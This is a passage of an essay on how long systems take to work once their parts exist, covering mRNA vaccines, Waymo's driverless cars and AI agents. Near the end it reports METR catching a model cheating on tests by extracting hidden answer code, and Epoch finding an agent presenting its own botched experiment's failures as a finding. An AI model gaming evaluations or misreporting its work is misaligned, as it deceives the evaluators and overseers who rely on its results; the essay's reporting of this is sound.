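$$\text{cases per month} = \frac{N}{2}\,r + \frac{N}{2}\,r(1-E) = \frac{N r}{2}(2-E)$$

CureVac planned its trial assuming about 29,200 usable participants, 60% efficacy and 0.15% of the placebo group falling ill each month. That gives 31 cases a month, so it would have taken about five months to reach the 160 cases it needed once everyone had received both doses. The company expected the trial to take nine months, including recruitment and vaccination. The actual monthly rate in the placebo group was about 0.77%, five times the planned rate, at which 160 cases would take about one month.

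These causes worked together, so nobody can assign each a precise share of the time saved. CureVac had government money, overlapping stages and a high infection rate, and its trial went from the first participant to the main result in about six months, but its vaccine did not work well enough. Money and fast trials let companies find out sooner whether their vaccines worked, but did not change whether they worked.

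### The platform after the emergency

The same platform took longer to produce a flu vaccine under more ordinary conditions. Pfizer and BioNTech began working together on an mRNA flu vaccine in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, Moderna's mFlusiva, in August 2026, five years and eight months after authorizing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Designing an mRNA for a flu protein was not the hard part, since Martinon had done it in 1993.

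Flu vaccines already existed, so Moderna compared its vaccine with a standard flu shot, not a placebo. This was a harder test because the standard shot already prevents some illness. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review the application because Moderna had not compared its vaccine with the high-dose flu shot recommended for people 65 and over. The agency reversed its decision a week later after protests from infectious disease experts, according to *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* from CIDRAP, a research center at the University of Minnesota. A federal panel backed the vaccine in June, according to CIDRAP's *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel*.

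The FDA fully approved mFlusiva for people aged 50 to 64. Approval for older people is provisional and depends on further evidence of safety and effectiveness. mFlusiva is Moderna's fourth mRNA product in the United States. The others protect against COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections.

In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who has questioned the safety of mRNA, ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, argues that the decision reverses scientific progress and puts millions of lives at risk. That is a critic's forecast, but the cut could slow work on vaccines that have no large market until an outbreak begins.

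Demand for the flu vaccine is also uncertain. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) cites skepticism about mRNA and the timing of strain selection. Flu vaccines are typically less than 50% effective at preventing infection, partly because the virus changes during the months it takes to make them with older methods. Moderna can make its vaccine faster, but this will improve the match with circulating strains only if regulators let the company choose the vaccine's strains later.

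## Driverless cars: from the first demonstrations to paid rides

A computer steered a van at highway speed in 1987, but the public could not pay for a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. In between, many people who saw impressive demonstrations thought the product was close. Most of the work on driverless cars has been making the system reliable and proving that it is, whereas the final trials of mRNA vaccines took a few months.

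### From the autobahn to Phoenix

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers in the mid-1980s. Computers were too slow to analyze whole images, so his program used a model of the van's motion to predict where the edges of the road would be in the next image, and examined only small patches there. In 1987 the van reached about 60 miles per hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 his group's sedan drove roughly 1,100 miles from Munich to Denmark and back, with the computer in control for about 95% of the way.

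Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began testing its own van in 1986. Dean Pomerleau, a researcher there, trained a small neural network to steer by showing it 30-by-32-pixel camera images while a person drove. In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan. A later program steered for 98% of the 2,849 miles, all but about 50, while the two men worked the brake and accelerator.

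DARPA, the agency that built the ARPANET, then offered prizes for vehicles that could drive with nobody on board. In its 2004 race across the Mojave Desert, the best entry covered a little over 7 of about 142 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007, six finished a course through a mock city, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars.

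Google hired leading members of the winning university teams and started its own project in 2009. Its first goal, which it met in 2010, was to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person touching the controls. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of Google's cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public.

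### Promises with dates

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driver's license at sixteen. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021. General Motors planned a large robotaxi service for 2019. None of this happened on time, and Ford and General Motors later gave up.

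Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the ingredients argument almost word for word in December 2015. He told *Fortune* that "we have all the pieces" and that the remaining work was to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments. He expected complete autonomy in about two years. Musk treated the remaining work as routine, but making the parts work in so many environments was the hard part.

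Waymo itself made a subtler mistake in 2018. It agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars, with the Jaguars due within about two years. Waymo was already testing some cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, so it was reasonable to think that the next bottleneck would be the supply of vehicles. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), the fleet stood at 4,000 in October 2026, about 5% of the 82,000 vehicles the two deals allowed. Those figures were maximums that Waymo did not have to reach, but it would have had no reason to negotiate for so many vehicles if it had expected a fleet of 4,000 eight years later.

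### Rare events and the march of nines

Most driving consists of a few common situations, and a program can get good at them quickly. The rest consists of a great many rare ones, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that something a driver might meet once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's fleet every week or every month. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year for sixty years covers about 800,000 miles. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about five such lifetimes.

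Developers can't prepare for these situations in the ordinary way because they have few recordings of them. Drago Anguelov, who led research at Waymo, said in 2021 that getting machine learning to deal reliably with cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem. If he was right, a necessary component was still inadequate three years after Waymo arranged to buy its minivans.

Andrej Karpathy led the AI side of Tesla's self-driving program from 2017 to 2022. In about 2014 a friend at the Google project had taken him on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he had thought the product was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described what followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% the third, and each one takes the same amount of work. If *f*₀ is the failure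 rate at the demonstration and *f* is the rate the product needs, then

$$\text{work} = k \log_{10}\frac{f_0}{f}$$

where *k* is the work per nine.

Suppose a demonstration car makes one serious mistake every 10 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with a reported injury about once every 265,000 miles, so matching that rate takes log₁₀(26,500), or about 4.4 more nines. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, 4.4 nines would take 7 to 11 years. Matching the death rate on American roads, about one per 92 million miles, would take seven nines and 12 to 17 years. The starting rate is invented and most mistakes do not injure anyone, so these figures show only that the rule produces delays of roughly the length that occurred.

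Karpathy's rule comes from experience rather than measurement, and there is reason to expect each nine to take more work than the last. When the remaining failures are ten times rarer, a fleet has to drive ten times as far to encounter them. The work per nine can stay constant only if developers also get ten times better at finding failures, through larger fleets or simulations that replay a rare event in many variations.

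A known failure can persist after a software update meant to fix it, even in a situation that isn't very rare, such as meeting a stopped school bus. In 2025 Waymo's cars were slowing or stopping for school buses with flashing red lights and then driving past them, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that a software update had reached every affected car by mid-November 2025. But most of the violations occurred after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out why. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

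### The cost of proving reliability

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of driving to measure them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how much. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, *p*, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about e⁻ᵖⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse, it has to drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

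$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles the test requires if no one dies. Google's cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles when the study came out. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. To measure the car's death rate to within 20%, a company would need to drive 8.8 billion miles.

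Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting more common events, much as high infection rates shortened the vaccine trials of 2020. The table applies the same calculation to the crash rates that Waymo publishes for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that would show the car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
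| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

The first row is a national figure for deaths, and the others count vehicles in crashes on city streets, so the rows are only roughly comparable. No real fleet would avoid every injury for long, but a few million miles are still enough to show that a car crashes much less often than people do. Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers at 7.1 million miles and another at 56.7 million. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

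By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 instead of 58.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the work. The weakest step is a correction for the roughly one in three injury crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and comes from cities with little snow. It also pools every software version since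 the service began. A company proving that its current version is safe would strictly have to restart the count each time it changed the software.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test deaths separately. At human rates about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles, and even a perfect record over that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's test. Waymo's record is not perfect if deaths count regardless of fault, because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco killed someone in a pile-up that included an empty Waymo. But distance is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016, since at 4 million miles a week Waymo drives 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

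### Where the service stood in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. By late October it had driven over 300 million miles in total, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

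The best recent count of rides covers only California, whose regulator publishes figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the total at about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. California then had a little over half of Waymo's fleet, based on the city figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week, though cars in the newest cities probably carry fewer riders.

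Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to Yicai's *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍* (2026). Meeting that target would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the closest rival with comparable numbers. It reported that its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 driverless rides in one week in October 2025. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Amazon's Zoox opened a free service in Las Vegas that September. Cruise, a General Motors company, had hundreds of cars on the road in 2023. That October one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

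### Is the problem solved?

When Patel asked in the 2025 interview why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was still far from finished. He would call it finished when people no longer need a driver's license. He gave several reasons for doubt, and there are now operating data relevant to each.

People still help the cars. A Waymo that cannot make sense of a scene can contact a remote worker, who might tell it which lane to take. Karpathy suspected that companies had moved the driver somewhere out of sight. Waymo replies that the workers supply information while the car does the driving, and that an outside audit confirmed this. In California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car between July and September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides and a little over one a minute across the state. If each stop took five minutes, about six workers on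 average would have been busy at any moment, for a fleet of roughly 2,000 cars. The count may leave out help given to moving cars, but it is hard to reconcile with a hidden driver for every car. The rate of these stops stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles for two quarters in a row, however, so the cars were not becoming more independent.

Critics also point out that Waymo drives only in areas that it has mapped in detail. Herger's figures add up to about 1,600 square miles in September 2026, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports a further expansion within a single week in October. Progress on freeways has been less steady, as Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Denver, where paid service began in September, will test its cars in snow.

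The strongest objection is about cost. Hong reports that the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown, and a company that is buying cars and expanding to new cities would lose money even if each ride paid for itself. But 47.9% of the miles Waymo's California cars drove that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Riders will pay for the service, but so far their fares haven't covered its cost, and investors and lenders have made up the difference.

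Waymo has nevertheless met the definition of a useful system since 2020, because people outside the project rely on it to get around. The table shows how long this took, counting from each point when an observer might have thought the parts were ready.

| Starting point | Year | Years until public driverless rides (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's van on the autobahn | 1987 | 33 |
| Computer steers across the United States | 1995 | 25 |
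| DARPA's mock city | 2007 | 13 |
| Google starts its project | 2009 | 11 |
| First ride alone on public roads | 2015 | 5 |

The years between these demonstrations and paid rides were a wait for a missing component rather than an integration lag. The last necessary component was software that could handle rare events. On the easy streets of suburban Phoenix, it became good enough only shortly before the service opened, so the integration lag there was short. An engineer looking over the parts in 1995 or 2007 would have seen cameras, computers and a car that drove well, and could have discovered what was missing only by driving millions of miles.

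## AI assistants and agents: from language models to working products

AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, already had the main parts of today's AI agents: a language model, tools for the model to use, and a loop that let it act repeatedly. It mostly failed, but by 2025 similar programs with better models were doing useful work. AI researchers can swap one model for another and rerun the same tasks within days, so they can test directly which part was limiting a system, whereas developers of driverless cars had to find the missing part by testing on the road.

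### Image recognition

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error, so the program can adjust every weight to reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. Three years later, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten postal codes.

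Recognizing everyday objects in photographs took much larger networks, which needed more computing and more labeled examples. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general computing. These chips do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs.

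In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network now known as AlexNet on 1.2 million of those photographs. Training took about a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Entrants in that year's ImageNet contest could make five guesses for each picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

AlexNet came three years after ImageNet and 26 years after backpropagation. It also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing the examples. Hinton's group had introduced dropout only that summer, and AlexNet did much worse on new pictures without it. If dropout was necessary, the lag was a few months. But the best networks of 2015 did without it, so dropout, like the modified nucleosides in mRNA vaccines, may only have been the first solution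 that worked.

### Chat assistants

Two of the techniques behind ChatGPT were published in June 2017. Google researchers designed the transformer, a network that relates every word in a passage to the others instead of reading them one at a time. This lets many chips work on a passage at once, so developers can train much larger models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using human feedback. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better, and about 900 comparisons were enough. The Google researchers were trying to improve translation, and neither group was building a chatbot.

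OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, came out in 2020. It had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI then trained versions of it on answers written by contractors and on the contractors' choices between answers. It made these models, called InstructGPT, its default in January 2022. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days.

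This comes closer than the other AI histories to a true integration lag. A language model and a method of learning from feedback both existed by mid-2020, and combining them cost little, yet InstructGPT took another 20 months to appear. The result for the small version of InstructGPT suggests that GPT-3 was already good enough. But ChatGPT used a stronger model, and nobody knows whether the public would have adopted an assistant built on GPT-3 itself.

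### Models that reason step by step

In 2022 Google researchers found that a model solved more math problems if the prompt contained examples worked out step by step. The model then wrote out its own steps, and could use each one to work out the next. On a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57%.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, two years and eight months after the first version of Google's paper. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write long chains of reasoning. This method rewards successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to them. On a qualifying exam for the US math olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

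OpenAI did not publish enough about its method for outsiders to tell which part came last. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025 and showed that a strong language model could learn to reason from problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but it needs a model that already solves some of the problems, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reward. The limiting factor may therefore have been the quality of the starting model.

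### AutoGPT in 2023

Researchers were giving language models tools by the end of 2021, when OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web for answers. ReAct, a method published in late 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Programs of this kind, which surround a model and give it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, are called scaffolding.

According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes the agent loop as straightforward. Each agent had a starting prompt, a set of actions, a history of messages, and a workspace where it could write files and run code. The user typed a goal, which the program sent to the model with the history. The model replied with a plan, a criticism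 of the plan and a command. The program ran the command, added the result to the history and prompted the model again.

Fortune (2023) suggested that free programs like this could threaten well-funded startups such as Adept AI, which had raised $415 million. It also warned that running one in a continuous loop could lead to large OpenAI bills.

On the blog Thought Eddies, one early user described asking AutoGPT for help with investments. The program searched for the state of the financial market, then for the best-performing stocks and funds, and downloaded a Forbes article. It then kept trying to download the same article, even after the user suggested something else to look for. Chatterjee reports in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that many developers had similar trouble and judged the program unfit for real use.

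VIPS, a college with an online engineering course, mentions two explanations for this. AutoGPT's scaffolding had no real planning layer and no way to consolidate memory or recover from errors, and GPT-4 easily lost track of its task. If the scaffolding was the problem, the parts were ready in 2023 and the delay came from integrating them. If GPT-4 was the problem, a necessary part was not yet good enough and the feasible date had not come.

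Later programs suggest that the model mattered more. Researchers have often tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reported bugs for an agent to fix. mini-SWE-agent is simpler than AutoGPT, with about 100 lines of code and no planning layer. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), it solved 52.8% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year.

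In 2024, researchers at Princeton ran the opposite experiment by giving GPT-4 better scaffolding. They built SWE-agent, which has commands designed for a language model to use. With a later version of GPT-4, it solved 12.5% of the tasks in the original, harder version of SWE-bench. This was more than three times the previous best system's 3.8%, but the agent still failed most of the tasks.

### How errors add up over many steps

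An agent that needs *n* steps, and gets each one right with probability *p*, finishes the whole task with probability

$$P = p^n$$

if one mistake ruins the task and the steps are independent. At 95% reliability, an agent completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
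| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

A model that is right 95% of the time seems good in conversation, where a person reads and corrects each answer, but it is nearly useless for long tasks in an agent loop. As with Karpathy's nines of reliability in driving, each extra nine lets an agent finish tasks about ten times as long. An agent can therefore go from failing to working when the model improves and the loop stays the same.

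An agent can also correct its own mistakes. If it catches and repairs a share *c* of them, then

$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time. AutoGPT repaired few of its mistakes, as the repeated downloads show.

Part of the reason is probably how developers trained GPT-4. A model that learns mainly by imitating human text gets few examples of how to escape a loop of its own failed attempts. Pomerleau had the same problem with the neural network that steered his van. Good drivers never showed it how to get back from the edge of the road, so he added images that made the van seem off course. Reinforcement learning helps because the model practices in situations created by its own mistakes.

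The formula is too simple because it treats an agent's errors as independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each model several times on the same tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Independent errors would have produced mixed results on nearly every task. An agent's failures therefore come largely from particular things it cannot do, and trying again does not fix those.

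### The same model in different scaffolding

The table shows how much scores varied when researchers kept the model fixed and changed the scaffolding. The first and last rows come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, the second from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), and the other two from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

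| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15 customer service tasks | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | HAL | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | 77.6% |

These gaps are often as large as those between generations of models. The GPT-4o result rests on a difference of four tasks, but larger studies support the same conclusion. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, in which the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by 28 points.

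Another study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), found that the scaffold had almost no effect on success. It ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold mostly affected how many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The models were all from 2026 and of similar strength, so we can infer little from the 2.7% about progress since GPT-4.

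The studies' results differ partly because they compared different scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three competent coding tools, whereas the HAL results compared a specialist coding scaffold with a general-purpose one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that the scaffold's effect depends on the test. On a scale where 1 means every scaffold ranks the models in the same order, it estimates 0.85 for a test on reproducing scientific papers and 0.15 for one on using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

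Scaffolding also seems to matter less for better models on the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, the best scaffold removed 30% of the failures that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the worst one. For the strongest models in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, which are from 2025, the figure was about 16%, part of which comes from a difference between two versions of the model. METR also found no significant difference when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own coding scaffold, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026.

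AutoGPT's delay was therefore mostly a wait for a better model, though some of it was integration. GPT-4 was unreliable even with good scaffolding, although bad scaffolding can halve a strong model's score. The two explanations overlap because developers trained later models to use tools in loops much like AutoGPT's, so some of the integration was done in training and looks like an improvement in the model, a component.

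### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures progress by the length of task an agent can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the agent's results to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

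GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. GPT-4, the model in AutoGPT, had one of about five minutes. By January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, as a METR researcher recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That is sixty times GPT-4's horizon, reached in under three years. METR ran most of these models in the same scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so better scaffolding explains little of the increase.

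In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 14.5 hours. At 80% reliability, its horizon was about one hour. The 14.5-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours on METR's page, according to Understanding AI. METR had begun to run out of hard tasks, because most tasks in its original measure took people eight hours or less. It now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

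Cheating made the next measurements even harder. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of the three robust.

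In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. Coding agents can therefore do some day-long tasks, and occasionally much longer ones, if the task is well specified and a program can check the result. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

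### Epoch AI's test on real work

Epoch has tried the same thing with its own jobs. In the first attempt, early in 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from the group's work, and the agents failed all three. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

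The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an employee would have to redo work of that quality. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that called for broader judgment, such as designing an experiment or interpreting its results. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

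In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch is one small organization judging its own kind of work, and it counts a task as automated only if the result needs no repair. By the October test, it had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Progress on freelance work has also been rapid, though scores remain low. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with a professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The share of projects on which an agent did at least as well rose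 from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, Import AI, 2026).

Whether AI agents are a useful system thus depends on their purpose. Programmers have relied on coding agents since 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code. No agent can yet take over an office job from start to finish. The agent failures Epoch reported suggest that the missing part is judgment in open-ended work, such as noticing that their own experiment is broken. More tools or a longer loop would not obviously supply it.

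### Are the lags shorter than in other fields?

The table gives two lags for each system. The first is measured from the last component on the usual list, and the second from a later component that, in hindsight, may also have been necessary.

| System | Last part on the usual list | Lag | Possible later part | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet, 2009 | 3 years | Dropout, 2012 | A few months |
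| ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-3, 2020 | 2½ years | InstructGPT's training, January 2022 | 10 months |
| o1, 2024 | Step-by-step prompting, 2022 | 2⅔ years | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Tool use, December 2021 | 3 years | Improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 4 months |

The last row uses the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was the first widely available model to solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. That is a loose test of whether a model was good enough, and a stricter one would shorten the lag further.

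The lags in the third column look short compared with the seven years from Lilienthal's last glides to the Wright Flyer, or the 27 years from the first mRNA vaccine in mice to one for the public. But the lags in the last column are no shorter than comparable ones in other fields. The Wrights flew the Flyer a year after they had a glider they could control, and the atomic bomb took at most a few months once the plutonium and the implosion system were ready.

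The usual lists of components also start late because people wrote them after the systems worked. In 2017, nobody was listing the transformer and a backflipping robot as components of a future ChatGPT. But people did think chatbots were close. Facebook opened its Messenger app to them in 2016, and companies built thousands. Facebook's own assistant, M, relied on human staff for much of its work and closed in January 2018. Counting from that boom gives a lag of six years to ChatGPT. For image recognition, counting from backpropagation gives 26 years, about as long as mRNA vaccines took.

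AutoGPT avoids this problem, because Richards put the parts together before anyone knew whether they were good enough. Claude Code came out 23 months after AutoGPT, which is quick, and there are reasons to think that AI moves faster than hardware. Developers can copy a model at almost no cost, and anyone who has built an agent loop can switch to a better model the day it comes out. In contrast, the Wrights' rivals could not balance their airplanes even with a better engine.

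But AutoGPT's developers did not have to improve the model themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and others were already spending billions of dollars on that, for many purposes besides agents. The 23 months mostly reflect how fast those companies' models improved, so they would be a poor guide to how long a system takes when nobody is already working on its missing part.

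## What studies of many inventions found

Historians write about aircraft, the atomic bomb and the internet because those systems worked and mattered, so a few famous cases can't show how long integration usually takes. Several researchers have collected dates for many inventions, and their results seem to conflict. On the largest list, more than half the inventions appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to build. Another study found that radical innovations took at least 50 years on average to go from concept to mass market.

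### Potter's list

Brian Potter's estimate for the Wright Flyer came from a larger exercise, *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), which the blog (Roughly) Daily reprints in part. Potter took about 190 inventions, dated 1800 to 1970, from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, how early a skilled team could have built each one in five years. The answers included an "earliest plausible" date, when such a team might just have managed it, and a later "earliest straightforward" date, when it should have had little trouble.

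Claude gave dates for 166 of the inventions. The earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the real one for 107 of them (64%), and the earliest straightforward date was within 50 years for 150 (90%). More than half were invented within ten years of the straightforward date. But 30 (18%) came more than a century after they were first plausible, and eight of those came more than a thousand years after. If all the inventions without dates had gaps of more than 50 years, the 64% would fall to 56% and the 90% to 79%.

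Someone who says "we have all the pieces" is in effect claiming that the straightforward date has passed. Potter's results for that date are therefore the closest thing to a direct test of the ingredients argument, and they support it, because most of the inventions followed within a few decades.

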